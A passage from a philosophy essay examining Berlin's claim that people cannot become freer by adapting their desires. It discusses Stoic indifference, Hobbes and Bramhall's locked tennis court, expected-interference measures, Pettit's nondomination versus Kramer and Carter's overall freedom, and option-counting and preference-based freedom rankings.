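The reverse case, in which someone gains a desire, is more useful. Suppose that a government forbids its citizens to visit a certain island, and that one citizen has never thought about the island until he sees a photograph of it in a magazine and longs to go. If freedom is nonfrustration, his choice between going and staying at home was free before he saw the photograph and unfree afterwards. Most people would say that the government took this freedom away when it passed the ban, and that the photograph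 only made him mind. The example has no noble sage to admire and no cruel warden to resent, so this judgement is a bit easier to trust. It is still a judgement about a case, however, and Epictetus would say that seeing the photograph had really harmed the man.

A better reason for accepting step 4 is that the purpose of a concept of political freedom is to let people describe, and complain about, what others are doing to them. The prisoner in year one can say that the warden is keeping her from leaving. If she could become free again while he went on doing exactly the same thing, the concept would be no use for describing what he does. Epictetus was advising people who often could not change what others did to them, so he had good reason to want a concept of freedom that depends entirely on the person following the advice.

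This makes step 4 well supported for political freedom and nearly unsupported for freedom in Epictetus's sense, which is roughly the distinction Berlin drew in 1969. As an objection to Epictetus, the argument is therefore mostly a restatement of the disagreement. It does have force against people who, like Berlin before Wollheim's review, believe both that freedom is doing what you want and that nobody gets free by giving in, and haven't noticed that these beliefs conflict.

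### The sage and the dictator

Berlin's argument is about a person who changes her own desires, but he also worried about a tyrant who changes other people's. *Freedom under an Indifferent Dictator* (Hindriks, 2016) starts from Berlin's observation that it would be counterintuitive if someone could become freer by changing her preferences. Hindriks calls it the *Stoic retreat problem* when a theory implies that people can free themselves merely by changing their own desires. The *deliberate dictator problem* is the implication that a ruler can free his subjects by conditioning them to want only what he allows.

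Berlin does not separate the person who tries to free himself by giving up desires from the dictator who claims to free his subjects by conditioning theirs. The two cases are a sentence apart in the lecture, and in the 1969 introduction he mentions making other people free, or himself, by conditioning. But they raise different objections. When Diogenes gives up his property, nobody is wronged, and the only possible objection to saying that he has freed himself is that this isn't what the word means. When the dictator says that he has freed his subjects, there is also a danger that he could excuse oppression. Accused of taking away their liberty, he could reply that they all do exactly as they wish, and he could use the theory to defend this reply. Berlin warns of both problems in 1969, when he says that mixing up spiritual freedom with the ordinary kind leads to confusion in theory and to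 the justification of oppression in practice.

The dictator is a more alarming example than the sage, but the objection he raises is less independent of the sage's case than it looks. Berlin himself insists that liberty is distinct from justice, happiness and culture. Someone who thinks that freedom is nonfrustration could therefore say that the dictator freed his subjects but also wronged them terribly by deceiving and degrading them. The theory would not justify his conduct, because making people free would not excuse what he did to them. The only remaining objection would be that he did not free them at all, which is the same objection about the meaning of "freedom" that applies to the sage.

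That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, though. Most people who theorise about freedom think that it is valuable and that governments should provide more of it. If they are right, the nonfrustration view implies that the dictator has done at least one valuable thing, and has done it cheaply, since showing films costs less than pulling down a wall. An official who accepted that view and cared only about his citizens' freedom would have no reason to prefer pulling down the wall. This counts against the view, even if other values would in the end rule out what the dictator did.

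The two problems can also need different solutions. A theory might say that a change of desire makes a person freer only if she brought it about herself, knowingly and without manipulation. On this theory, the dictator could not make people freer by manipulating their desires, but the sage could still free himself in his cell. Anyone who finds the sage's claim absurd needs a theory on which desires make no difference to how free a person is, whoever changed them. Such a theory, if it succeeds, also solves the problem of the dictator.

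Berlin's account of freedom as open doors looks like a theory of this kind, but it doesn't cover everything he says about the "hidden persuader". An advertiser who makes people crave one brand of soap has closed no doors, because people can still buy the other brands. By the 1969 account, they are as free as they were before. Yet Berlin puts the advertiser next to the tyrant and calls the result "the very antithesis of political freedom". The tyrant has presumably also forbidden the alternatives, so closed doors explain what is wrong in his case. To explain what is wrong in the advertiser's case, Berlin would have to rely on the Kantian passage about conditioning, which is about being one's own master and so belongs to positive freedom.

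### Are the grapes really sour?

The charge of sour grapes, that the sage is deceiving himself, is a separate objection, because a sage could be honest with himself and still be no freer.

The fox calls the grapes sour because he failed to reach them, and if the branch had been lower he would have thought them sweet. The Stoics can say that their view doesn't depend on what they can reach, because they deny that release or high office is good even for people who have it. This suggests testing indifference by removing the obstacle and seeing whether the indifference survives.

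Suppose the governor pardons two prisoners who have both said for years that getting out would make no difference to their happiness. One weeps with joy and calls it the best day of her life. It looks as if, like the fox, she had only claimed not to care. The other was a true Stoic, and she should be as indifferent as before.

The Stoic will also walk out, which complicates the test. Freedom of movement is a preferred indifferent, so she has reason to select it once she can, and an observer would see both women leave. The difference would show only if the governor changed his mind and had them both rearrested, because the Stoic ought to be able to return to her cell as calmly as she left it.

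There are some reports of how actual Stoics did when things were available to them. Epictetus gained his freedom and could have gone after the comforts he had told others to despise. According to Simplicius, who wrote a commentary on the *Handbook* some four centuries later, his house in Rome needed no bolt, since it had nothing in it but a straw mattress and a mat. Epictetus himself tells of owning an iron lamp, hearing a noise at the window one night, running down and finding it gone. He decided to buy a clay one the next day. (He did run, though.)

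Seneca is a less convincing example. He praised poverty but was one of the richest men in Rome, and the historian Tacitus reports that an enemy asked by what philosophy he had made three hundred million sesterces in four years. In another work, Seneca answered that a wise man would rather be rich but would not mind losing the money. This is the correct Stoic answer, but a man who liked being rich would also give it.

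None of this is strong evidence, since much of it comes from admirers or the men themselves. But the answer is at least coherent, and it shows that a person can place little value on what she lacks without making the fox's mistake.

Berlin might reply that his charge of sour grapes was wider than this. The doctrine he describes is that "what I cannot be sure of, I cannot truly want", which covers things that are within reach but insecure. On this reading, the Stoics noticed that anyone might fail to get what they want, or lose it afterwards, and decided in advance that nothing so insecure was worth wanting. A consul who despises his office while holding it would then not be a counterexample, because he can't be sure of keeping it.

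Whether this wider charge is fair depends on which Stoic argument is meant. The argument that money is not a good, because someone might spend it on heroin, would apply even to money that nobody could take away. But the *Handbook* often tells readers to withdraw their desire from whatever is not up to them because they will otherwise be disappointed and afraid. Berlin describes this argument accurately, since it does go from "I can't be sure of it" to "I shouldn't want it". It may be sensible advice for avoiding disappointment, but it gives no reason to think that those things are not worth having.

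Chrysippus's remark about illness falls somewhere between the two, since what he pursues depends on what he can get. But he would have said all along that neither health nor illness was good or bad, and the fox can't say anything like that about the grapes.

If the Stoic answer succeeds, it clears the true Stoic of self-deception but creates a different difficulty for freedom as nonfrustration. She never wanted to be outside in the way that other people do, so when the warden locks her in, she has no desire to give up and no need to retreat. She prefers only to judge and act well, which she can do in a cell. If a choice is free whenever the preferred option is open, then imprisoning her has not made her less free. Step 4 doesn't apply, because she has not accommodated herself to anything. To say that the warden has reduced her freedom, one has to hold that a closed door reduces a person's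 freedom even if she never wanted to go through it.

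## Is a choice free if the option the person does not want is closed?

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes and John Bramhall, the Anglican Bishop of Derry, disagreed about whether a locked door makes a person less free if that person never tries to open it. Bramhall used a tennis court as his example. The two had met in Paris in 1645, where they debated free will in front of the future Duke of Newcastle, and they continued the argument in writing for years.

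Hobbes defined liberty as the absence of external impediments to action, but he also said that a man is free as long as he has not finished deliberating. Bramhall thought these statements contradicted each other. Suppose a man is wondering whether to play tennis while the door of the court is locked. He is free by the second statement because he is still deliberating, but not by the first, because the locked door is an external impediment.

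Hobbes, in *The English works of Thomas Hobbes of Malmesbury, Volume 05 (of 11)*, replies that an impediment is "an opposition to endeavour". A man who is still deciding whether to play tennis is not yet endeavouring to play, so the locked door does not oppose any endeavour. Hobbes adds that the man doesn't know the door is shut, and that it is no impediment to him "till he have a will to play". If he then decides not to play, perhaps because he feels unwell or doesn't want to risk his money, he goes home unhindered.

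Hobbes applied the same definition to rivers. He says water has the liberty to run down its channel but not across it, because the banks stop it. On this view, an impediment holds back a motion already under way, so the banks of a dry riverbed are not impediments.

Bramhall thought an outward impediment could exist whatever the man was thinking. In a later exchange he adds that deliberating produces no new external impediment, so a man who was free before he made up his mind must still be free afterwards. The same reasoning applies to the tennis player. His decision did not affect the door, which was locked both before he thought about tennis and when he went home.

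Hobbes blamed the disagreement on Bramhall's poor grasp of English, but it also bore on Hobbes's own belief that every action has causes that make it necessary. Bramhall objected that these causes must then impede everything a man doesn't do, leaving him free to do only what he actually does. Hobbes answered that causes which take away a man's endeavour do not oppose it, since none remains to oppose. This lets him say that people are free even though causes make their choices necessary. It also implies that a warden who gets a prisoner to stop wanting to leave has not impeded her by doing so, and that his lock then doesn't impede her either.

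### What would have happened if he had tried

Berlin's 1969 account of freedom as open doors commits him to Bramhall's view. On that account, the tennis player was not free to play, assuming someone else locked the court.

Whether the man was free depends on what would have happened if he had tried to play. He walked home without touching the door, so his afternoon would have looked the same if the door had been open. In general, on freedom as noninterference, a choice between A and B is free only if nobody would stop the person from doing whichever one they tried.

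A man may be unfree to play even when the door is open. Suppose the porter dislikes him and would slam the door if he saw him coming. The man stays at home, so the porter never has to act, but the man was still not free to play. Matthew Kramer, a legal philosopher at Cambridge, allows for cases like this in *Freedom and the Rule of Law* (2010). His definition of unfreedom counts other people's dispositions to act as well as their actions, whether or not the person makes an attempt.

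The test should ask what would have happened if the man had tried to play, not what would have happened if he had *wanted* to. Groucho Marx's joke that he didn't want to belong to any club that would have him as a member shows why. Suppose a club would gladly admit him, and that this is exactly why he doesn't want to join. For him to want to join, the club would most likely have to be one that turned him down. So if he had wanted to join, the club may well have refused him. A test that asked about wanting would then count him as unfree, even though the club would let him in if he tried to join.

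Someone who has adapted has Groucho's problem in reverse. Because she can't leave, the prisoner in year six no longer wants to. If she did want to, that might well be because the warden had unlocked the door, and then she could go. A test based on whether she could leave if she wanted to could therefore count her as free to leave, which is the result Berlin was trying to avoid. It is safer to ask what would happen if she tried to open the door today, with the lock and the warden exactly as they are. Defenders of negative freedom need to mean something like this when they speak of what a person "might desire".

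### Expected interference

It is often uncertain what would have happened, and the porter may not be completely predictable. This suggests using probabilities, as the political philosopher Robert Goodin and the philosopher Frank Jackson did in their 2007 paper "Freedom from Fear". In their opening example, quoted in Goldwater's *Freedom and Actual Interference* (2020), they would like to paint their house white, but a city ordinance forbids it. If only actual interference made them unfree, they would be free until the constable knocked, which seems too late. If the mere possibility of interference made them unfree, they would have to worry about constables who were never going to come. Goodin and Jackson conclude that freedom is the absence of *probable* external impediments to action.

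In a choice between A and B, their proposal is to minimise expected interference:

P(A) × P(interference if A) + P(B) × P(interference if B)

Here P(A) is the probability that the person chooses A, and P(interference if A) is the probability that somebody interferes if they do.

Suppose a man can either go to the tennis court or stay at home. The porter at the court turns him away nine times out of ten, and nobody ever bothers him at home. He is keen on tennis and chooses the court with probability 0.8, so his expected interference is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.72. Over a hundred evenings, he would set out about eighty times and the porter would send him home about seventy-two times.

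Then he gets discouraged and takes up chess. Now he chooses A with probability 0.1, and his expected interference is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.09. It has fallen by seven-eighths, though the porter is as hostile as before. If the man lost all interest in tennis, it would fall to zero.

The sum also rises when a person acquires a desire, so by this measure the man who saw a photograph of the forbidden island lost freedom by seeing it. If all the probabilities are either 0 or 1 and people always choose what they prefer, expected interference is 1 when the preferred option is closed and 0 when it is open. The measure is then equivalent to freedom as nonfrustration, so it has the same problem with people who adapt their desires.

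Pettit makes this objection in the 2011 paper where he put Berlin's argument into steps. If minimising expected interference made people freer, they could gain freedom by becoming less likely to choose the option that others would block. He grants that people who can't get the obstacle removed, and so can't have a free choice, may reasonably settle for a second-best aim, the best chance of getting what they want. Changing what they want is one way to improve that chance.

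Officials can also reasonably use the formula to decide which obstacle to remove first. If a city can repeal only one of two pointless ordinances, it would do better to repeal the one that stops thousands of people than the one that would stop only one person. But this use of the formula takes the citizens' wishes as given. It doesn't show that the city could have made people just as free by talking them out of wanting white paint.

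Probabilities as such are not to blame for the problem. The trouble comes from multiplying by P(A) and P(B), the chances that the person will choose each option. If we leave these out and ask only how likely interference would be if he tried A, the answer is 0.9 before and after he takes up chess. We could also give each option a fixed weight of one half, and then the sum would stay at 0.45. Either way, the porter's behaviour would count and the man's enthusiasm wouldn't, which is what Berlin wanted. (The price is that a door the man cares about deeply gets no more weight than one he would never notice.)

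### Flattering the porter

The tennis player could also win over the porter. He brings the porter cigars, laughs at his jokes and agrees with him about the government, until the porter likes him enough to let him in whenever he turns up. The probability of interference if he tries A drops from 0.9 to 0, while his desire to play stays as strong as ever. Nobody would now stop him from playing or from staying at home, so his choice is free according to the view of freedom as noninterference.

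Pettit thinks that anyone who accepts Berlin's argument that a person can't become free merely by adapting their preferences to somebody who obstructs them should also accept that they can't become free merely by ingratiating themselves with that person. But if freedom is noninterference, ingratiation would make them free whenever it worked. Pettit concludes that freedom requires both open doors and the absence of a doorkeeper who could shut them whenever he liked, which is freedom as nondomination.

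In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) traces the idea to the Romans, who used *dominatio* for the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master's will, however much leeway the master chose to give. He says that one agent interferes in another's choice by removing an option, replacing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. An agent dominates the choice by having the power to interfere more or less at will, whether or not they ever use it.

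Pettit gives the example of an employer who has the power to fire a worker for speaking out about politics, but who decides at election time to let everyone say what they like. The worker speaks her mind and keeps her job, but only because her employer allows it. Pettit calls this latitude and says that it doesn't amount to liberty. The worker might not even know that her employer had this power. If she found out years later, she would realise that she had lacked full freedom at the time, even though she was never punished.

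The two views also disagree about interference that a person has asked for. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, repeats Pettit's example of a drinker who gives a friend the key to his alcohol cupboard and tells her to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice. That night he begs for the key and she refuses. She is interfering with him, but on his own instructions, so on Pettit's view she neither dominates him nor makes him unfree. The drinker has dealt with an unwelcome desire without giving it up or putting himself at someone else's mercy.

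Pettit and Berlin agree that a prisoner who has stopped wanting to leave isn't free, but they disagree about a prisoner who charms the warden into leaving her cell unlocked.

Berlin may not have to follow Pettit here, because adapting and flattering change different things. The porter would still have turned the tennis player away after he took up chess, but he changed his mind when the man brought the cigars, and the man could then walk through a door that had been closed to him. The reason for denying that adaptation frees people was that it leaves others' conduct towards them unchanged, which isn't true of flattery that works. The fourth step in the numbered form of Berlin's argument was about accommodating oneself to an obstacle, whereas successful flattery removes the obstacle, at least for now.

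Pettit could answer that the real obstacle was the porter's power, and that the man has only persuaded him not to use it. The porter does still have that power, and many people will find the answer persuasive, particularly if they picture the man having to laugh at the porter's jokes every evening for twenty years. But the answer assumes that unused power is an obstacle, and someone who thinks freedom is noninterference will not accept that as a premise.

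### Barry and the apple

Kramer and the political philosopher Ian Carter reply differently. They argue that their own version of noninterference already explains what is wrong with having to flatter people, so a new concept of freedom is unnecessary.

Moen explains their reply with an example from Kramer. Barry, a large bully, stops Ernest from eating an apple. Ernest grovels to him for a while, and Barry later lets him eat it. Barry would have responded to grovelling in the same way from the beginning, so even before Ernest grovelled, he was free to eat the apple later, provided he grovelled first. By grovelling he used a freedom he already had, though it may look as if he gained a new one.

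This may seem an odd way of winning the point, since it makes Ernest free to eat the apple later in spite of Barry. The second half of the reply explains what Barry has taken away. Carter and Kramer distinguish the freedom to do a particular thing from a person's *overall freedom*, which depends on which combinations of actions are open to them. Take just two questions: whether Ernest grovels and whether he eats. Without Barry there are four combinations:

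- grovel and eat
- grovel and don't eat
- don't grovel and eat
- don't grovel and don't eat

Barry removes the combination in which Ernest keeps his dignity and has his apple. However much Ernest charms Barry, he can only choose from the three combinations that remain, and he is less free overall than he would be if Barry left him alone. Kramer makes the same point about domination in general. A dominated person may be able to disobey, and may be able to do many other things, but she can't disobey *and then* do whatever the punishment would prevent.

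The reply also covers some cases of adaptation. If a porter admitted only people who had stopped caring about tennis, a man could get in by losing interest, but he could never play while he still wanted to. This too would reduce his overall freedom, because people can otherwise play tennis and be keen on it at the same time.

So Carter and Kramer don't need to say that unused power is itself an obstacle to explain why flattery doesn't seem like liberation. Their explanation works well for Barry, who would stop Ernest if Ernest didn't grovel. It is less clear that it works for someone gentler.

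Suppose Barry would stop Ernest only with probability *p* if Ernest did not grovel. In this toy count, the expected number of combinations open to Ernest is 4 − *p*. With the original Barry, *p* is 1 and the number is 3. If Barry has mellowed and *p* is 0.01, the number is 3.99, and Ernest has almost as much freedom as he would have without Barry. Kramer's method of measuring overall freedom is much more complicated, but it also makes the loss depend on how likely interference is.

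Pettit objects to this dependence. As Goldwater describes the dispute, Carter and Kramer accept that whether a master's power makes a slave unfree is an empirical matter of likelihood, while Pettit thinks that being a slave is conceptually connected to being unfree. A master could be so fond of his slave that he would almost certainly never interfere, whether or not the slave flattered him. On a measure that depends on probability, the fonder the master is, the freer the slave is. For Pettit, the slave can act only because the master is willing, even when that willingness is certain. Pettit wants interference to be outside the powerful person's control, not merely improbable.

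Pettit's argument was also about freedom in a particular choice. Even if Ernest's overall freedom has shrunk, we can still ask whether he is free in the choice between eating and not eating once Barry has become his friend. Carter and Kramer have to say that he is, because on their view he is free to do either.

### How much power is too much?

Pettit's own view faces a difficulty. If a person is unfree whenever somebody *could* interfere with them, then probably everyone is unfree all the time. A neighbour could lock the tennis player in a shed, or half the town could band together to keep him off the court. Moen lists several critics, including Kramer, who have argued on such grounds that nondomination is impossible.

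Pettit replies that interference need not be impossible, as long as nobody can get away with it. The law will punish a neighbour who locks people in sheds, but not a porter who refuses to admit someone to a private club. By Pettit's "eyeball test", people have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. In his 2026 paper he adds that this protection need not all come from the law, since social norms or the prospect of being ostracised may be enough to restrain a powerful person.

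This is sensible, but it brings Pettit's position closer to that of his opponents. Many people break the law and escape punishment, and the law itself depends on the wills of police officers and judges. If protection only has to be good enough, one might say that it is good enough when interference is sufficiently unlikely. Moen argues that the institutions that would let citizens pass the eyeball test look much the same as those that would increase their overall negative freedom, since reliably enforced rights do both.

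The two still differ, as the tennis player's case shows. He might be safe from the porter because the club's rules forbid turning members away and the committee would sack any porter who did, or because the porter likes him. Both could make interference equally improbable, say one chance in a thousand. But in the first case he could insult the porter and still play. Carter and Kramer can explain this too, because the rules make an extra combination of actions available to him. They can't say, however, that he would be worse off in the second case if the porter's affection would survive any insult. Pettit can say this, because the porter would still have the power to close the door.

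### Walls, laws and kind masters

Goldwater defends noninterference in another way. He thinks Carter and Kramer should never have conceded that a slave with a kind master might suffer no actual interference. In his view, this mistake comes from thinking of interference as something that happens at a particular moment, like a shove.

Goldwater begins with a prisoner who sits still. If the walls interfered with her only when she pushed against them, she could free herself by not moving, which is absurd. He says we should reject that assumption about walls and keep the idea of freedom as noninterference. The walls interfere with her all day because they rule out things she could otherwise do. They would stop her if she pushed because of what they are like now, so the interference is actual and only the attempt is hypothetical. By the same reasoning, the locked door interfered with Hobbes's tennis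 player, although he never went near it.

Goldwater extends this from walls to laws. If it is illegal to paint a house white, the law interferes with everyone who owns a house, not just those it is enforced against. He treats a law that is never enforced like a wall with a hole in it. A slave where slavery is legal therefore faces interference at every moment, however indulgent her master. The laws might forbid her to get an education, denounce slavery in public or hide her children from an auction. Her master's permission doesn't change that, just as a Mafia boss's permission doesn't make someone free to commit murder.

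Goldwater also has a good explanation of why the kind master seemed to leave his slave entirely alone. If the slave asked to be freed, the master would either agree, which would end the slavery, or refuse, which would be interference. So we can imagine a master who never interferes only if we imagine a slave who never wants anything the master would refuse. Goldwater says that Pettit fails to distinguish the lucky slave, whose master is kind, from the contented slave, who has learned not to ask.

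That is a serious objection to Pettit's favourite example, and it uses Berlin's own principle that a closed door counts even if nobody tries it. The fact that a slave got everything she asked for therefore doesn't show that she is free from interference. Pettit's other well-known example has the same weakness. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Nora's husband denies her nothing within the accepted life of a banker's wife. Goldwater points out that those limits, and the law that gave a husband authority over his wife, closed a great many options to her before her husband did anything.

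The argument doesn't work against every doorkeeper example, though. No law keeps the tennis player out of the club. Only the porter could, and he has decided to let the player in. Goldwater says that a prisoner surrounded by guards instead of walls would be free to go if the guards chose to let her, just as if a wall had a gap in it. By the same reasoning, he must say that the tennis player is free to enter. But elsewhere he suggests that being subject to another person's will is itself a lasting state of interference. If that includes being subject to the friendly porter's will, he agrees with Pettit about this case and just calls domination "interference."

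### Can Berlin stop at open doors?

Pettit has another reason to think Berlin's position is unstable. He argues that if freedom shouldn't depend on what the tennis player happens to want, it shouldn't depend on what the porter happens to want either. Hobbes requires only that the door be open given both men's actual wishes. Berlin requires it to be open however the player's wishes might change. Pettit requires it to be open however the porter's wishes might change as well, and he thinks there is no good reason to accept Berlin's requirement without also accepting this one.

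There is a reason to stop, however. The man is free to play if he would succeed in playing if he tried, so we have to imagine him trying. The porter's attitude already affects the answer, because the attempt would fail if he is hostile and succeed if he is friendly. To know what the man can do this evening, we don't also need to ask what he could do if the porter were a different sort of person. We would need to ask that to know how secure the man's position is, which is a good question but not obviously the same one.

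A follower of Berlin could also say that the porter's hold over the man is objectionable for some reason other than its effect on his freedom. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit answers in his 2026 paper, takes this view. Kolodny thinks people's main claim is against standing beneath another person in a hierarchy, and he does not treat this as a matter of freedom. On his account, the man with the cigars might be able to play tennis and still have a complaint, because he has to act as an inferior to do it. This would suit Berlin, who insisted that liberty and equality were different things.

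Kolodny's account does not cover everyone whom Pettit would count as dominated. On Pettit's reading, Kolodny thinks nobody is subordinate to a more powerful person unless the difference in power registers with them in some way. So if the tennis player has no idea that the porter could keep him out, and the porter has never considered using his power, Kolodny would find no subordination and Berlin would find no lack of liberty. Only Pettit would say the player lacks freedom. It is hard to have strong feelings about this case, so it is a rather weak basis for giving up Berlin's view.

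Berlin can therefore require only that doors be open, and Pettit's parallel doesn't show that he contradicts himself. But he has to accept some unwelcome conclusions. For example, if the porter retires and his successor dislikes the tennis player, Berlin must say that the player has lost a freedom he really had, and that he had gained it by giving the porter cigars.

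## Can freedom be measured by what a person wants?

On Berlin's account of open doors, the prisoner is not free to leave in year one or in year six. But people also make claims about overall freedom, such as that a new law has made everyone less free. Nobody can do everything, so these claims require some way of adding up a person's open doors and comparing the totals.

Anyone who measures freedom by adding up open doors has to decide whether the person's desires affect how much each door counts. If they ignore desires, the door to a broom cupboard adds as much freedom as the door to the street. If they give more weight to the doors a person cares about, the warden's lock takes away less of the prisoner's freedom once she stops caring about the way out, so she seems to have gained freedom by giving in.

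### Traffic lights and religion

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor gave a well-known example of what goes wrong when desires are ignored in *What's wrong with negative liberty* (1985, first published in 1979). In the version of his argument given in *A Defense Against Attacks on Negative Liberty* (Doyle, 2020), people care more about freedom of religion than about the freedom they lose at traffic lights, although many stop at lights several times a day and worship only once a week. A driver who meets six red lights a day stops forty-two times a week, while a ban on churchgoing would stop him once. Taylor imagined someone using this kind of count to argue that communist Albania, which had abolished religion but had very few traffic lights, was freer than Britain.

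Taylor concludes that some freedoms matter more than others because they serve more important purposes. He then argues that if freedom is tied to a person's purposes, her own fears and baser desires can make her unfree by defeating those purposes, and she may even be wrong about what her purposes are. He gives the murderer Charles Manson as an example of someone who was wrong. Doyle objects that somebody else would then have to decide which purposes count, which would turn freedom into its opposite. That doesn't seem to follow, since I can be mistaken about what matters to me without anybody else having the right to correct me. One can also accept that some freedoms matter more than others without accepting that a person's own desires can make her unfree. Religious freedom could be a large freedom because religion matters so much to believers, even if only other people can take it away.

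Doyle also replies to the comparison itself. He thinks Taylor miscounted, because freedom of religion consists of many freedoms. If a country required everyone to be Amish, people would lose the freedom to choose their transport, clothes, hairstyle, profession and education, and the restrictions would apply at every hour of the day. Conversely, if you had to wait for a green light before every step, and the light could stay red for a day, you would soon offer to give up your religious freedom to be rid of it. So perhaps people care more about religion because a ban on it would stop them from doing more things. Doyle adds that even people who rarely worship have reason to fear how far such a ban might spread.

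This is a good reply to Taylor's arithmetic, but quantity doesn't seem to explain everything. Suppose one town makes everybody stand still for a minute every Friday at noon while it tests its sirens. Another town forbids a one-minute prayer that a few residents say at the same time. The first rule prevents far more actions than the second, but the people who say the prayer would much rather live in the first town, even if they were certain that the ban would never spread. Someone who still wants to measure freedom by counting actions can answer that these people have lost only a little freedom, though they value it greatly. That is consistent, but then knowing how much freedom people have is rather little help in judging what they have reason to complain of.

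### Where counting comes from

Counting options may look like something nobody would seriously propose, but it follows from assumptions that seem harmless. The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) asked how to rank *opportunity sets*, meaning sets of options from which a person can choose one, by how much freedom of choice they offer. They proposed three axioms, which in plain words are roughly these:

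1. Any two sets with one option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. Two different options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Suppose the options are ways of getting to work. By the first axiom, having only a train offers as much freedom as having only a red car. By the third, we can add a bus to both, so {train, bus} offers as much freedom as {red car, bus}. Likewise, {red car, bus} offers as much as {red car, bicycle}, and repeating this reasoning shows that all pairs offer equal freedom. By the second axiom, any pair offers more freedom than any single option. Adding a further option to both sides shows that three options offer more than two, four more than three, and so on. The only possible ranking is therefore by number of options, a rule that Pattanaik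 and Xu themselves call a "naive principle".

The third axiom is probably the main problem. The train and the red car tie, so the axiom requires that they still tie when a blue car is added to both, giving {train, blue car} and {red car, blue car}. But the blue car adds very little for a person who already has a red one, and a good deal for a person who has only the train. How much an option adds seems to depend on which options are already there, and the axiom rules this out.

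Counting options does give the right result for the prisoner, however. She can stay but not leave in both year one and year six, so her score is the same however she feels about it. Nor could a government raise its subjects' score by conditioning them for decades to want less. But counting gives every option the same weight, so the government could close the law courts and open a second car park without lowering the score.

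### Berlin's five criteria

Berlin saw that counting wouldn't do. In a long footnote to the 1958 lecture, Berlin says that the extent of someone's negative liberty might at first seem to depend simply on having at least two alternatives. But a man who betrays his friend under threat of torture also had an alternative, since he could have chosen the torture, and he can reasonably say that he did not act freely. Berlin then lists what the extent of a person's freedom seems to depend on:

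- how many possibilities are open to him
- how easy or difficult each one is to bring about
- how important they are in his plan of life, given his character and circumstances
- how far deliberate human acts open and close them
- what value he, and the general sentiment of his society, put on them

Berlin doubts that anyone can even count possibilities of action precisely, because they are not "discrete entities like apples". The five criteria must also be combined, and he expects the result to be vague and open to dispute. He still thinks we can give good reasons for saying that the average subject of the King of Sweden is a good deal freer than the average citizen of Romania, even if we can't measure the difference exactly.

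The third criterion solves Taylor's problem, since religion has a much larger place in most believers' plans of life than driving through a junction without stopping. But it also makes a person's freedom depend partly on their desires again, in the same lecture where Berlin argues that nobody becomes freer by giving them up.

Suppose the prisoner divides ten points between leaving and staying according to how important each is in her plan of life. In year one she gives nine points to leaving and one to staying, so the warden leaves her one-tenth of what matters to her. By year six she has built her life around the library and her friend, and she gives two points to leaving and eight to staying. Her score has risen from one-tenth to eight-tenths behind the same locked door. (Berlin didn't propose any such arithmetic, and would have disliked it, but anybody who gives weight to importance will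 get a change in the same direction.)

Berlin might say that a plan of life is more stable than a desire. The prisoner could lose the wish to leave and still plan to bring up her daughter, which she can't do from a cell. This reply helps for a while, but people also revise their plans, and she could revise hers over ten years. Berlin himself says that importance depends on a person's circumstances, and hers include being locked up.

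Berlin's last criterion, the general sentiment of the prisoner's society, might help more. Most people think that being able to leave a prison is valuable, whatever the prisoner has come to think, so this criterion could keep her score low. But it would do so only as long as other people had not adapted too. Berlin's tyrant conditions all his subjects, and if he succeeds, their general sentiment will no longer value the options he has taken away.

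Berlin seems to hold that desires don't affect whether a door is open but do affect how much its being open matters. These claims are compatible. The prisoner is equally unfree to leave in both years, but the second claim implies that she is less unfree overall in year six, which is close to what Berlin set out to deny. Richard Arneson, an American philosopher, examined this wavering in his 1985 paper "Freedom and Desire". He called it an "intelligent vacillation" and suggested that Berlin had trouble because he had almost noticed something about comparisons between different people.

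Such comparisons give a strong reason for counting desires when measuring freedom. Suppose a government bans chess, and one of two neighbours is a grandmaster while the other has never learned the rules. The law forbids both the same activity, but it is hard to believe that it takes the same amount of freedom from each. The obvious explanation is that the grandmaster wants to play chess and has built his life around it.

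If a grandmaster's love of chess explains why he lost more freedom than his neighbour when chess was banned, it is awkward to deny that he has lost less once that love is gone. Ten years after the ban, he may have taken up gardening and be as indifferent to chess as his neighbour. The two men are now allowed to do the same things and want to do the same things. Someone who still thinks the grandmaster is less free has to point to how he stopped wanting to play. Elster does something like this when he counts only what a person autonomously wants to do. Without appealing to his past, they must say that both men lost the same amount from the start, or that both are now equally free.

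### Bob gives up medicine

A *preference-based freedom ranking* is a rule that uses someone's preferences over options to compare how much freedom different sets of options offer. After 1990, a number of economists and philosophers tried to build such rankings. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, credits the economist Amartya Sen with leading the way, by building rankings on the intuition that how free a person is depends on how valuable the available options are.

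Costella tests such rankings with the example of Bob, who can become either a doctor or a farmer and prefers to be a doctor. Then a new government closes every university that teaches medicine, and because he can no longer become a doctor, Bob comes to prefer farming. His set of options has shrunk from {doctor, farmer} to {farmer}. She thinks a plausible ranking should put the first set above the second whichever preferences it uses, because Bob's new preference didn't give him back the option of becoming a doctor.

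She uses a rule that Clemens Puppe and Yongsheng Xu published in 2010. It relies on the idea of an *essential* option, one whose removal would reduce the freedom a set offers. To compare two sets A and B, we first pool their options into one large set, A ∪ B. Then we pick out the essential options in the pool, written E(A ∪ B), and count how many of them each set contains:

A offers at least as much freedom as B if and only if #[E(A ∪ B) ∩ A] ≥ #[E(A ∪ B) ∩ B]

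Here # means "the number of options in". The rule does not specify which options are essential. If all of them are, the rule simply counts options. Costella first supposes that the essential options are the ones in the pool that the person likes best after weighing everything she cares about that bears on the choice.

Pooling {doctor, farmer} and {farmer} gives {doctor, farmer}. While Bob prefers medicine, the only essential option is being a doctor. Only the first set contains it, so the first set ranks higher, 1 to 0. After Bob adapts, the only essential option is being a farmer. Both sets contain it, so they tie at 1 to 1. By this rule, closing the medical schools reduced Bob's freedom only until he adapted.

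This result doesn't depend on how many options are closed. If Bob could have chosen among a hundred careers and the government closed ninety-nine of them, the original set and the reduced set would still score 1 each once he liked the remaining career best.

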